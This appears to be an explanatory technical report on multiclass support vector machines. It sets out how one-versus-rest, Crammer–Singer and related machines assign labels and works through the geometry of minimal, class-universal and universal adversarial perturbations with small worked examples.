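# Multiclass support vector machines: how they assign labels, and how adversarial perturbations differ from the two-class case

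## What is a support vector machine, and what can a perturbation do to the two-class version?

A support vector machine is trained on examples whose classes are already known, and then assigns classes to new inputs. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, gave the method its standard form and tried it on optical character recognition. Their version separates two classes, and later versions handle K classes, usually by scoring each class and picking the one with the highest score.

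Like many other classifiers, a support vector machine can assign a different label after a small, well-chosen change to the input. With two classes, a few lines of algebra describe these changes completely. This report starts with the two-class case because the multiclass results apply the same algebra to pairs of classes.

### The two-class machine

The machine takes an input as a vector x, a list of d numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for instance, becomes a vector of 784 brightness values. Training produces a weight vector w, also of length d, and a single number b. The machine computes the score

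w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and assigns the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form the boundary between the two labels. This set, w·x + b = 0, is a hyperplane: a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3, and the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. The vector w stands at right angles to it, and an input x lies at distance |w·x + b| / ||w||₂ from it, where ||w||₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of w. The sign of the score therefore gives the side of the boundary, and its absolute value, divided by ||w||₂, gives the distance.

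If some hyperplane separates the training examples without error, many do. The support vector machine picks the one with the largest margin, meaning the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training example. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no label, so one can fix the scale by giving the nearest examples scores of exactly +1 or −1. The margin is then 1/||w||₂, so maximizing it means finding the shortest w that satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example xᵢ with label yᵢ. The examples that meet this condition with equality are the support vectors. Cortes and Vapnik showed that the optimal w is a weighted sum of the support vectors alone, so removing the other examples from the training set would not move the boundary.

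Real data rarely separate cleanly. The hinge loss measures how badly an example violates the condition:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)).

An example on the correct side with a score of size 1 or more costs nothing. One on the correct side with a score of size 0.6 costs 0.4, and one on the wrong side with a score of size 2 costs 3. The soft-margin training problem adds these costs to the length of w:

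minimise ½||w||₂² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

A large value of the constant C penalises violations heavily, while a small one tolerates more of them in return for a wider margin. Cortes and Vapnik pointed out that minimising the number of training mistakes directly is NP-complete in general (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently), whereas minimising the sum of violations leads to a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. They also obtained curved boundaries by replacing dot products with a kernel function, which amounts to drawing the hyperplane in a space of transformed inputs.

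The attacks below depend only on the trained w and b. Su, Li and Cui (2022) note in *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations* that their two-class results hold for any model with the same decision function, regardless of how it was trained.

### Perturbations and their sizes

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) defines an adversarial perturbation as a vector r, small by some agreed measure, such that the machine gives x + r a different label from x. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines an adversarial example as a nearby point whose assigned label differs from the true one. The two definitions agree whenever the machine labels x correctly. The first is more convenient for geometry because it depends only on the machine's boundary and not on the true label.

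Whether a perturbation r counts as small depends on how its size is measured, and three measures are common. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of r, the ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes. On an image, an ℓ∞ limit allows a slight shift in every pixel at once, while an ℓ1 limit allows the attacker to put the entire change into a single pixel. Zhao cautions that such norms are imperfect models of what people notice, but they define exactly how much the attacker can change.

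Adding r to an input changes its score by w·r, whatever the input is. The largest value of w·r for a perturbation r of size 1 is the dual norm of w, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines for an arbitrary norm. The dual norms in the three cases are as follows.

- For ℓ2 perturbations the best r points along w, and the dual norm is ||w||₂.
- For ℓ∞ perturbations the best r moves every coordinate by 1 in the direction of the sign of its weight. The contributions add up to |w₁| + … + |w_d|, the ℓ1 norm of w.
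- For ℓ1 perturbations the best r puts everything on the coordinate with the largest weight, and the dual norm is the ℓ∞ norm, max |wⱼ|.

The ℓ∞ case explains much of the trouble with high-dimensional inputs. Suppose every weight in a machine for 784-pixel images has magnitude 0.01. Shifting one pixel by 0.1 moves the score by only 0.001, but shifting every pixel by 0.1 in its harmful direction moves the score by 0.784, most of the way from a support vector's score of 1 to the boundary. Zhao regards this calculation as the clearest reason to think adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents, because it shows that many weak features can all move the wrong way together.

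An untargeted perturbation aims to give one input any other label, and a targeted perturbation aims at one chosen label. With two classes these are the same, because there is only one other label. A class-universal perturbation is a single fixed vector meant to relabel all inputs of one class. A universal perturbation is a single fixed vector that the attacker adds to every input of every class, which is convenient because the attacker computes it only once. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced universal perturbations for neural networks that classify photographs.

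The success of such a vector is usually measured by the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes, regardless of the true label. A perturbation that turns a wrong label into the right one therefore counts as a success, and a fooling rate of 40% need not mean that accuracy fell by 40 percentage points. The literature is a little imprecise about this. For example, the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes universal perturbations as causing misclassification but gives the fooling rate as a count of changed labels.

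Throughout, the attacker knows w and b (the white-box setting) and alters inputs only after training. A black-box attacker can only query the machine, or build a substitute and hope that perturbations that work on the substitute also work on the original. Full knowledge is the simplest assumption and also the pessimistic one. If a white-box calculation shows that no perturbation below a certain size can change a label, an attacker who knows less cannot do it either.

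### The smallest perturbation of one input

Take an input x with a positive score s = w·x + b. To bring it to the boundary, r must lower the score by s, so w·r = −s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·r| is at most ||w||₂ ||r||₂, and hence

||r||₂ ≥ s / ||w||₂.

Equality holds only when r is parallel to w. Writing r = −t·w turns the condition w·r = −s into t||w||₂² = s. Hence t is s divided by the square of ||w||₂, and so

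r = −(w·x + b) w / ||w||₂².

The same formula covers inputs with a negative score, for which r points along +w. In both cases, the attacker moves x along the perpendicular to the hyperplane. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds an attack on neural networks from this formula, and Su and colleagues proved the formula for support vector machines.

The point x + r lies exactly on the boundary, where the score is zero and the label is a matter of convention, so in practice the attacker has to overshoot a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply their final perturbation by 1.02, while Su and colleagues add a small positive constant to |w·x + b| in the formula. The robust radius, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, is therefore strictly a limit that an attacker can approach as closely as they like.

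For other measures of size the argument is the same with the dual norm in place of ||w||₂. Zhao gives the general result:

robust radius = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w).

This gives a guarantee as well as a method of attack. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) states the guarantee for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations. If a correctly labelled input has a score larger in absolute value than ε times the dual norm, no perturbation of size up to ε can change its label. The guarantee cannot be improved, because some perturbation always attains the dual norm.

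A two-dimensional example compares the three sizes. Let w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The input x = (3, 1) has score 9 + 4 − 5 = 8 and label +1.

| Size of r measured in | Dual norm of w | Robust radius of x | Perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 8/5 = 1.6 | (−0.96, −1.28) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | (−1.14, −1.14) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 8/4 = 2 | (0, −2) |

All three perturbations lower the score by 8. The numbers in the third column are not comparable because each row uses a different measure of size.

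The formula also implies that, when a hyperplane separates the training examples, the margin is the smallest ℓ2 robust radius among them. A machine that maximises the margin therefore also maximises the robust radius of the training example closest to the boundary. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* identifies the most robust linear classifier for a given norm as the one with the largest margin in that norm. The standard machine keeps ||w||₂ small, so it has this property only for ℓ2 perturbations. The guarantee does not cover new inputs, which may fall closer to the boundary than any training example did.

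The direction of r matters most for the comparison with many classes. For ℓ2 perturbations, it is always −w or +w. The input x enters the formula only through its score, which determines the size and sign of the perturbation. The smallest perturbations for two images of the same class therefore differ only in strength, even if the images look very different. Su and colleagues trained a two-class machine on handwritten zeros and ones and found that the light and dark areas were reversed between the perturbation images for the two digits, consistent with the formula.

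### One perturbation for many inputs

The class-universal problem is easy because the shortest path to the boundary has the same direction for all inputs on one side. Suppose the attacker wants to relabel positive inputs with a single vector of ℓ2 size ε. Adding −εw/||w||₂ lowers every score by ε||w||₂, which relabels exactly the positive inputs closer than ε to the boundary. No vector of the same size lowers the scores further, so none can relabel a positive input that this one misses. For negative inputs, the attacker uses +εw/||w||₂.

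Su and colleagues prove that no single perturbation r can relabel inputs on both sides of the boundary, so a universal perturbation is impossible. Suppose that no input lies exactly on the boundary and that r relabels at least one positive input x. Then w·x + b is positive while w·x + b + w·r is negative, so w·r must be negative. Any negative input z has the new score w·z + b + w·r, which is the sum of two negative numbers, so z keeps its label. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that a perturbation which relabels some negative input leaves every positive one alone. The proof holds for r of any size, however it is measured, so even a perturbation large enough to wreck the image would fool at most one class.

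This puts a ceiling on the fooling rate. Let θ be the share of inputs that the machine labels positive before the attack. A universal perturbation can relabel at most all of these or at most all of the others, so

fooling rate ≤ max(θ, 1 − θ).

Adding one vector to every input can relabel at most half of a data set that the machine splits evenly, and at most 90% if the machine labels 90% of inputs positive. On a finite data set, the attacker reaches this limit by pushing the larger class across the boundary until its farthest member has crossed. Every input then has the same label. With K classes, the label no longer depends on a single score, and one vector may relabel inputs from as many as K − 1 classes.

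Below the ceiling, the attacker has to choose which class to attack. If F₊(ε) is the share of positive inputs closer than ε to the boundary, and F₋(ε) is the corresponding share of negative inputs, then the best fooling rate with ℓ2 size ε is the larger of θF₊(ε) and (1 − θ)F₋(ε). Su and colleagues derive a formula of this kind for classes with Gaussian distributions, but they always attack the larger class. That choice is right for a large ε, which their main theorem assumes, but it can be wrong for a small one.

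The machine with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 is enough to show it. Give it five inputs:

| Input | Score | Label | Distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 8 | +1 | 1.6 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | +1 | 1.0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | +1 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0) | −2 | −1 | 0.4 |

Three of the five inputs have the label +1, so θ = 0.6 and the ceiling on the fooling rate is 60%. A perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.5 can shift all scores up or down by 2.5. Shifting them down relabels only (1, 1), for a fooling rate of 20%. Shifting them up relabels both negative inputs, for a rate of 40%, even though the negative class is smaller. A perturbation of size 1.7 can shift the scores by 8.5. Shifting them down by that much relabels all three positive inputs and reaches the ceiling, while shifting them up still relabels only the two negative ones.

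## How do one-versus-rest and Crammer–Singer machines choose a label?

A linear machine for K classes has a weight vector w_k and a number b_k for each class k. Given an input x, it computes K scores,

s_k = w_k·x + b_k, for k = 1, …, K,

and assigns the class with the largest one. This is the highest-score rule, which papers usually write with the operator argmax. Crammer and Singer (2003), in *Ultraconservative Online Algorithms for Multiclass Problems*, call w_k the prototype of its class and treat the score as a measure of similarity between the prototype and the input. A machine that reads handwritten digits from 784-pixel images has ten prototypes, and so 7,840 weights plus the ten numbers b_k.

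The rule depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change the label. The assigned class's lead over another class is its own score minus that class's score, and the label stays the same as long as all K − 1 leads are positive. With K = 2, the sign of the single difference s₁ − s₂ = (w₁ − w₂)·x + (b₁ − b₂) decides the label. This is the ordinary two-class machine with w = w₁ − w₂ and b = b₁ − b₂.

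One-versus-rest and Crammer–Singer machines both assign the label with the highest score. They differ only in how training chooses the weights. If both methods produced the same weights, the two machines would label every input identically, and any perturbation that caused one to misclassify an input would do the same to the other.

### K separate training problems

The one-versus-rest method runs the two-class machine K times. For class k, it gives the label +1 to the training examples of that class and −1 to all the others, and then solves

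minimise ½||w_k||₂² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − zᵢ(w_k·xᵢ + b_k)),

where zᵢ is the +1 or −1 that example i received. The K problems use the same inputs with different labels, and none of them depends on the solution of another. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, describe this as the most common way to build a multiclass machine out of two-class ones.

Each of the K machines has a sign of its own, so one might try to assign x to class k whenever s_k is positive. The trouble is that K separate signs need not add up to one label. Take three machines for inputs with two coordinates, x = (x₁, x₂):

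s₁ = 2x₁ − 1, s₂ = 2x₂ − 1, s₃ = −2x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5.

| Input | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | Classes with a positive score | Highest-score rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −3 | −3 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| (0.3, 0.2) | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | none | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | −5.5 | 1 and 2 | 1 |

The signs of the scores determine a single label only for (−1, −1). All three machines reject (0.3, 0.2), and two accept (2, 1). Choosing the highest score gives one label in both cases, but for (0.3, 0.2) the highest score is only 0.1 above the next.

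Comparing scores in this way assumes that a score of 3 from one machine counts for more than a score of 1 from another, but training does not enforce this. Multiplying w₂ and b₂ by 4 leaves the sign of the second machine's score unchanged for every input, but raises its score for (2, 1) from 1 to 4. This exceeds the first machine's score of 3, so the label changes from 1 to 2.

Training fixes the scale of each machine's scores separately. When a hyperplane separates class k from the rest, the size of machine k's score is the input's distance from the hyperplane divided by that machine's margin, as in the two-class case. Suppose x lies 2 units inside the boundary of class 1, whose margin is 1, and 1 unit inside the boundary of class 2, whose margin is 0.25. The scores are 2 and 4, so the rule picks class 2, even though x lies deeper inside class 1. Classes close to their neighbours get longer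 weight vectors, so an attacker can change their scores more with a perturbation of the same size.

Another drawback, according to Bandeira and colleagues, is that every machine trains on unbalanced data. With ten classes of 100 examples, each machine sees 100 positive examples and 900 negative ones. This does little harm if a hyperplane separates the class cleanly from the rest, because examples beyond the margin add nothing to the training loss, however many there are. The imbalance matters when no such hyperplane exists, because training must then trade errors on a small class against errors on all the others.

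A small example on a line makes this concrete. Put one training example of a "left" class at −2, one of a "middle" class at 0 and one of a "right" class at 2. The outer classes are easy to separate from the rest, and for a large enough constant C their machines come out as

s_left = −x − 1 and s_right = x − 1.

The middle class is harder to separate because no single cut on the line puts 0 on one side and both −2 and 2 on the other. By symmetry, the best slope for its machine is zero, which leaves a constant score b. For b between −1 and 1, each of the two negative examples has a loss of 1 + b and the positive example has a loss of 1 − b. The total loss, 3 + b, is minimized at b = −1, so the middle class scores −1 everywhere. At x = 0, all three classes score −1. At x = −0.1, the left class has the highest score, −0.9, and at x = 0.1 the right class does. The middle class ties at x = 0 and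 is outscored everywhere else, so its training example has a robust radius of zero.

More generally, the highest-score rule puts the boundary between classes i and j where s_i = s_j, but none of the K training problems compares s_i with s_j. Each problem determines where one machine's score is zero, so training sets the boundaries that decide the labels only indirectly.

### One joint training problem

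Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, start instead from a notion of margin for several classes at once, which leads to a single training problem for all K weight vectors. In the form that Su and colleagues use, the problem is to choose w₁, …, w_K and one number ξᵢ for each training example so as to

minimise ½ Σ_k ||w_k||₂² + C · Σᵢ ξᵢ

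subject to w_y·xᵢ − w_k·xᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for every class k other than the right class y of example i, and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The constraints require the right class to lead every rival by at least 1, and ξᵢ measures the worst shortfall. At the optimum each ξᵢ is as small as the constraints allow, which gives the loss on one example:

Crammer–Singer loss = max(0, 1 + strongest rival's score − right class's score).

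The original Crammer–Singer machine has no bias terms b_k. One can add them, but Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel (2016) remark in *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification* that efficient training algorithms for that version had been missing. A simple workaround is to give every input an extra coordinate fixed at 1, so that class k's weight on this coordinate serves as b_k. This does not affect the analysis of perturbations, because the attacker cannot change the extra coordinate.

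One-versus-rest fits the same template. Its K problems share no weights, so solving them separately is equivalent to minimising the sum of their objectives, in which each example's loss is the sum of K hinge losses. The table compares the two losses for an input whose correct class is class 1.

| Scores (s₁, s₂, s₃) | One-versus-rest loss | Crammer–Singer loss |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3.5, 2) | 0 + 4.5 + 3 = 7.5 | 0 |
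| (1, −0.5, −2) | 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0 |
| (2, 1.6, 1.4) | 0 + 2.6 + 2.4 = 5 | 0.6 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose class 1 is the correct label and the scores are (5, 3.5, 2). Class 1 leads its strongest rival by 1.5, which exceeds the required margin of 1, so the Crammer–Singer loss is zero. The one-versus-rest loss is 7.5 because classes 2 and 3 should have scored −1 or less. Subtracting 4 from all three scores gives (1, −0.5, −2), which leaves the label and the leads unchanged but reduces the one-versus-rest loss to 0.5. The one-versus-rest loss therefore depends on the overall level of the scores, which has no influence on the label. With scores of (2, 1.6, 1.4), the label is still correct, but the lead is only 0.4 and both losses are positive.

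If the one-versus-rest loss is zero, the Crammer–Singer loss is also zero, because the right class has a score of at least 1 and every other class has a score of at most −1, so the right class leads by at least 2.

The same difference appears in training by small gradient steps. In Crammer–Singer training, an example with a positive loss raises the score of its correct class and lowers the score of the strongest rival, leaving the other scores unchanged. Once the correct class leads that rival by 1, the example stops contributing to the updates. In one-versus-rest training, the same example keeps lowering the score of every wrong class that scores above −1, whether or not that class is close to overtaking the correct one.

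Doğan and colleagues show that joint training makes the weight vectors of a Crammer–Singer machine sum to zero. Adding the same vector v to all K weight vectors changes no lead, and therefore no loss, but it does change the total squared length Σ_k ||w_k + v||₂², which is smallest when v is minus the average of the w_k. If the trained weight vectors did not sum to zero, subtracting their average would reduce this total without changing the loss. Because they sum to zero, the K score changes w_k·r caused by any perturbation r also sum to zero, so an attacker who raises some scores must lower others. One-versus-rest weight vectors need not sum to zero.

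For the three examples on the line, joint training with numbers b_k reaches zero loss:

s_left = −x − 1, s_middle = 0, s_right = x − 1.

The outer classes have the same scores as in the one-versus-rest machine. The middle score rises from −1 to 0 because joint training only requires the middle class to outscore the others at x = 0, not to have a negative score at −2 and 2. Points between −1 and 1 now get the middle label, so the middle training example has a robust radius of 1. Under one-versus-rest training its radius was zero, and any perturbation could change its label.

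The loss is still in use. Adhikari and Zeng (2026), in *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers*, call minimising it "a textbook algorithm" and study the effect of an adversary who replaces some of the training examples. They point out that with more than two classes, the corrupted examples can pull the solution towards any of the K − 1 wrong classes. Their method clusters the data and discards suspicious examples before learning. They prove that it learns accurately if the classes are well separated and the adversary has replaced at most a share 1/(4096K²) of the data, which for ten classes is about one example in 410,000. The result does not protect against changes to an input after training.

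### Summing over rivals, and voting

The machine of Weston and Watkins (1999) is also jointly trained, but it adds up the shortfalls against all rivals instead of taking the worst one:

Weston–Watkins loss = Σ over rivals k of max(0, 1 + s_k − right class's score).

For the scores (2, 1.6, 1.4) this gives 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, compared with a Crammer–Singer loss of 0.6. The two losses are zero for exactly the same inputs. They differ most when many other classes score just below the right one, since the Crammer–Singer loss depends on only one of them. Doğan and colleagues note that Vapnik, and Bredensteiner and Bennett, independently developed equivalent machines at about the same time. Doğan and colleagues multiply every lead by ½ in their formulas, so that the two-class machine is an exact special case. This factor only rescales the weights and the constant C.

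One-versus-one voting avoids comparing scores from different machines. It trains a two-class machine for every pair of classes, using only examples from those two classes. This requires K(K − 1)/2 machines, or 45 for ten classes. Each machine votes for one of its two classes, and the class with the most votes wins. Bandeira and colleagues list smaller and better balanced training problems as the benefit and more computation as the drawback. The pairwise results can also form a cycle, in which class 1 beats class 2, class 2 beats class 3, and class 3 beats class 1. The highest-score rule never produces such a cycle, because K numbers always have an order. Results about perturbations that assume one score per class therefore do not carry over directly to voting.

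### Which method labels more accurately?

Hsu and Lin (2002) and Rifkin and Klautau (2004) compared multiclass machines experimentally, and Rifkin and Klautau defended one-versus-rest as competitive with more elaborate methods. Doğan and colleagues object that both studies left out some well-established machines. They compared nine machines, with both linear and Gaussian kernels, and recommend Weston–Watkins for its good accuracy and fairly fast training, or one-versus-rest if training time is a major concern. Their recommendations mildly support joint training, but not the Crammer–Singer version, whose loss they criticise.

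The difference can be much larger when the classes are hard to separate one at a time. Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, built an artificial problem with ten classes and 100-dimensional inputs that a linear machine can in principle label without error. They drew the inputs at random from a ball and labelled them by the highest-score rule, using ten weight vectors that lie in one random plane. They trained linear machines with two losses on 10,000 examples and tested them on another 10,000, repeating the procedure five times.

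The Crammer–Singer loss gave an average accuracy of 94.4%. The other loss, a generalisation of the one used in the LogitBoost algorithm, averaged 87.5%. In one of the five runs it gave only 82.6%, against 94.2% for Crammer–Singer. This second loss is a one-versus-rest loss because it can be rewritten as the sum of K two-class losses, one for each class, with the logistic function ln(1 + e^(−t)) in place of the hinge max(0, 1 − t).

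Long and Servedio's explanation is that weight vectors confined to a plane resemble one another, so a good machine has to give high scores to several classes at once. The Crammer–Singer loss allows this as long as the right class scores highest, but the logistic sum keeps pushing the other scores down. Real data may not be arranged so awkwardly, and the experiment does not directly test the one-versus-rest support vector machine, because the hinge loss reaches zero and the logistic function never does. But the middle class on the line has the same weakness with the hinge loss, so the logistic function cannot be the whole explanation.

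### What the losses favour when labels are noisy

The result puzzled Long and Servedio because the loss that did worse is consistent, a theoretical advantage that the Crammer–Singer loss lacks. Roughly, minimising a consistent loss leads to the best achievable accuracy when there is unlimited data and the scores can be any functions of the input, not just linear ones. Assigning each input to its most probable class achieves this accuracy.

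To see why, take an ambiguous input that belongs to class 1 with probability 0.4, to class 2 with probability 0.35 and to class 3 with probability 0.25. The best label is class 1. Now suppose the machine gives class 1 a lead of g over two equal rivals, with g at most 1. With probability 0.4 the right class is class 1 and the Crammer–Singer loss is 1 − g. With probability 0.6 it is another class and the loss is 1 + g. The expected loss is

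0.4(1 − g) + 0.6(1 + g) = 1 + 0.2g,

which is smallest at g = 0. Favouring the most probable class makes the loss worse, and one can check that no other choice of scores beats a three-way tie.

The one-versus-rest hinge loss fails on the same input. For a class with probability p and a score s between −1 and 1, the expected loss is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 + s) = 1 + (1 − 2p)s. If p is below one half, the expected loss is lowest at s = −1. All three classes here have probabilities below one half, so they all get a score of −1.

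Minimizing the expected value of Lee, Lin and Wahba's loss gives the most probable class the highest score. The loss requires the K scores to sum to zero and adds max(0, 1 + s_k) for each wrong class k. If class k has probability p_k, it contributes (1 − p_k) · max(0, 1 + s_k) to the expected loss. Because the scores sum to zero, the K quantities 1 + s_k sum to K, and the expected loss is smallest when the entire sum is on the class with the smallest 1 − p_k, which is the most probable class.

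| Loss | Scores with the smallest expected loss | Label |
|---|---|---|
| One-versus-rest (hinge) | (−1, −1, −1) | three-way tie |
| Crammer–Singer | three equal scores | three-way tie |
| Weston–Watkins | (1, 1, 0), or the same plus a constant | tie between classes 1 and 2 |
| Lee–Lin–Wahba | (2, −1, −1) | class 1 |

Tewari and Bartlett proved in 2007 that the Crammer–Singer and Weston–Watkins losses lack the property, and Long and Servedio adapt Tewari and Bartlett's construction for the Crammer–Singer case. Doğan and colleagues report that the loss of Lee, Lin and Wahba has the property, citing Tewari and Bartlett, a 2007 paper by Liu, and the loss's inventors. Wang and Scott have since studied how to extend margin-based losses from two classes to many.

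The Crammer–Singer and one-versus-rest losses can fail this way only on inputs where no class has a probability above one half, which is almost never true of clearly written digits. If class 1 had a probability of 0.6, the expected Crammer–Singer loss would be 1 − 0.2g for leads g up to 1, and the minimum would correctly give class 1 a lead of 1. When no class exceeds one half, the loss favours small leads, which an attacker can easily reverse.

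Consistency also assumes complete freedom in choosing the scores, which a linear machine does not have. Long and Servedio therefore ask only whether, when some linear machine labels everything correctly, minimising the loss over linear machines finds one that is nearly as good. For the Crammer–Singer loss, it does. Multiplying all the weights of the correct machine by a large number leaves its labels unchanged but raises nearly all leads above 1, so the expected loss can be made as small as one likes. The loss on a wrong label is always at least 1, so a machine with a small expected loss can make only a few errors. The argument works for any family of scoring functions that allows such rescaling, including neural networks with no squashing function on their outputs.

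Even with unlimited data, minimising the logistic sum can leave avoidable errors. Long and Servedio's counterexample has eight classes, whose weight vectors point in eight evenly spaced directions in the plane, and the only inputs are those eight vectors. The classes alternate between rare, with probability 1/20 each, and common, with probability 1/5 each. The true weight vectors label every input correctly, but minimising the logistic sum gives the common classes such long weight vectors that they outscore the rare classes on the rare classes' own inputs. All four rare inputs therefore get the wrong label, for an error rate of 20%.

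Doğan and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments that machines with consistent losses can fail to find proper boundaries when the feature space has few dimensions. Consistency in the original sense is therefore a poor guide to choosing a loss for linear machines.

It is not the last word for more flexible machines either, because a support vector machine minimises its loss together with the length of its weights. Glasmachers, in *Universal Consistency of Multi-Class Support Vector Classification*, argues that one therefore cannot infer from an inconsistent loss that the machine is inconsistent. The ambiguous input illustrates the point. Suppose that all training examples sit at one input of length 1, in the proportions 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Leave out the numbers b_k, and set C = 1, applied to the average loss. Minimising the full objective then gives these scores:

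| Machine | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-rest | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Weston–Watkins | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Crammer–Singer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty on length stops the one-versus-rest and Weston–Watkins scores before they reach the tie that minimises their losses, and at that point the scores rank the classes correctly. With a much larger C, the ties return. The penalty doesn't help the Crammer–Singer machine, because three scores of zero minimise both the loss and the length for any C. Glasmachers also claimed to have proved that the Crammer–Singer machine is universally consistent, meaning that it approaches the best possible accuracy for every distribution of the data, but this example contradicts that claim. When Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel returned to the question in 2016, they singled out Weston–Watkins and one-versus-rest as universally consistent despite an inconsistent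 loss, and only for a particular range of settings.

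## What regions do the competing scores produce?

The highest-score rule divides the input space into regions, one for each class that has the highest score for some input. To change an input's label, an attacker must move it out of its region, so the shapes of the regions determine which perturbations succeed. With two classes, the only possible arrangement is two half-spaces, one for each class, separated by a hyperplane.

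With K classes, an input x gets label i if class i has a positive score lead over every rival j:

(w_i − w_j)·x + (b_i − b_j) > 0 for all j ≠ i.

Each of these K − 1 conditions selects the inputs on one side of a hyperplane, so the region of class i is an intersection of K − 1 half-spaces. The hyperplane for class j is the pairwise boundary between i and j. Its normal is w_i − w_j, which in general does not point along w_i or w_j. With two classes, however, the normal does point along w₁ if w₁ and w₂ sum to zero, as they do after Crammer–Singer training, because then w₁ − w₂ = 2w₁.

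*On the complexity of piecewise affine system identification* (2015) counts K(K − 1)/2 pairwise boundaries for a machine with K classes. Ten classes have 45 boundaries, and each class's region depends on nine of them. The boundaries are not independent, because wherever class 1 ties with class 2 and class 2 ties with class 3, class 1 also ties with class 3. The boundary between classes 1 and 3 therefore passes through every point where the other two meet.

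Real inputs also have limits, such as the darkest and brightest values of a pixel. In *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers*, Xiao, Stibor and Eckert add two half-spaces per feature for these limits, for a total of at most K − 1 + 2d, or 1,577 for ten classes and 784 pixels. Some half-spaces may be redundant, meaning that removing them leaves the region unchanged, so a class can have fewer than K − 1 neighbours. Xiao and colleagues assume that the K weight vectors are linearly independent, which is never true of vectors that sum to zero, but their argument about the regions holds without this assumption.

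### Every region is convex

With linear scores, the region for each label is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Suppose x and z both get label i. At a point a fraction t of the way from x to z, the lead of class i over any rival j is (1 − t) times its lead at x plus t times its lead at z. Both leads are positive, so their weighted average is too, and the point gets label i. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) gives essentially this proof for the last layer of a neural network, where a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

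Each region is convex, so a machine that labels two images "4" also labels every blend of them "4". Convexity also means that if an attacker keeps pushing an input in one direction, the input cannot re-enter a region it has left. With K classes, its label therefore changes at most K − 1 times, however far the attacker pushes it.

Having convex regions also limits how well the machine can fit its training data. If one class has examples at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and another has an example at (0, 0), no choice of weights labels all three correctly. *Tverberg's theorem and multi-class support vector machines* (2024) notes more generally that any model with convex regions must mislabel some data when the convex hulls of the classes overlap. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them all. In the plane, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around them.

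### Three classes in the plane

A machine with three classes, two features and no numbers b_k is enough to show most of the geometry. Let

w₁ = (1, 1), w₂ = (3, 0), w₃ = (−4, −1).

The scores of an input (x₁, x₂) are then x₁ + x₂, 3x₁ and −4x₁ − x₂. The weight vectors sum to zero, so the three scores of any input also sum to zero. All three pairwise boundaries are lines through the origin.

| Classes | Boundary | Normal | Visible in direction | Shared score there | Third class's score there |
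|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | x₂ = 2x₁ | (−2, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 | −6 |
| 1 and 3 | x₂ = −2.5x₁ | (5, 2) | (−1, 2.5) | 1.5 | −3 |
| 2 and 3 | x₂ = −7x₁ | (7, 1) | (1, −7) | 3 | −6 |

Only half of each line where two classes tie separates two labels. At (1, 2), classes 1 and 2 tie at 3 while class 3 scores −6, so a small step across the line changes the label from one of the tied classes to the other. At (−1, −2), classes 1 and 2 tie at −3 and class 3 has the highest score, 6. Crossing the line there changes which class comes second, but the label stays 3. Because the scores sum to zero, a tie at t leaves the third class with −2t, so the half that separates labels is always the one where the tied score is positive.

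*Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and Ma, 2026) calls the visible part the effective decision boundary. It measures the size of this part by the probability that a point drawn from a Gaussian distribution on the hyperplane, centred at the origin, falls on it. For each pair in the example this probability is one half. With more classes it can be zero. Take four classes with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The first and third classes tie on the line x₁ = 0, where both score zero, but one of the other two classes has a positive score everywhere on that line except at the origin. If an attacker moves an input in a straight line between the regions of the first and third classes, the input must pass through another class's region or exactly through the origin.

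The three visible rays divide the plane into wedges:

- Class 1 wins between the directions (1, 2) and (−1, 2.5), an angle of about 48 degrees.
- Class 2 wins between (1, −7) and (1, 2), about 145 degrees.
- Class 3 wins between (−1, 2.5) and (1, −7), about 166 degrees.

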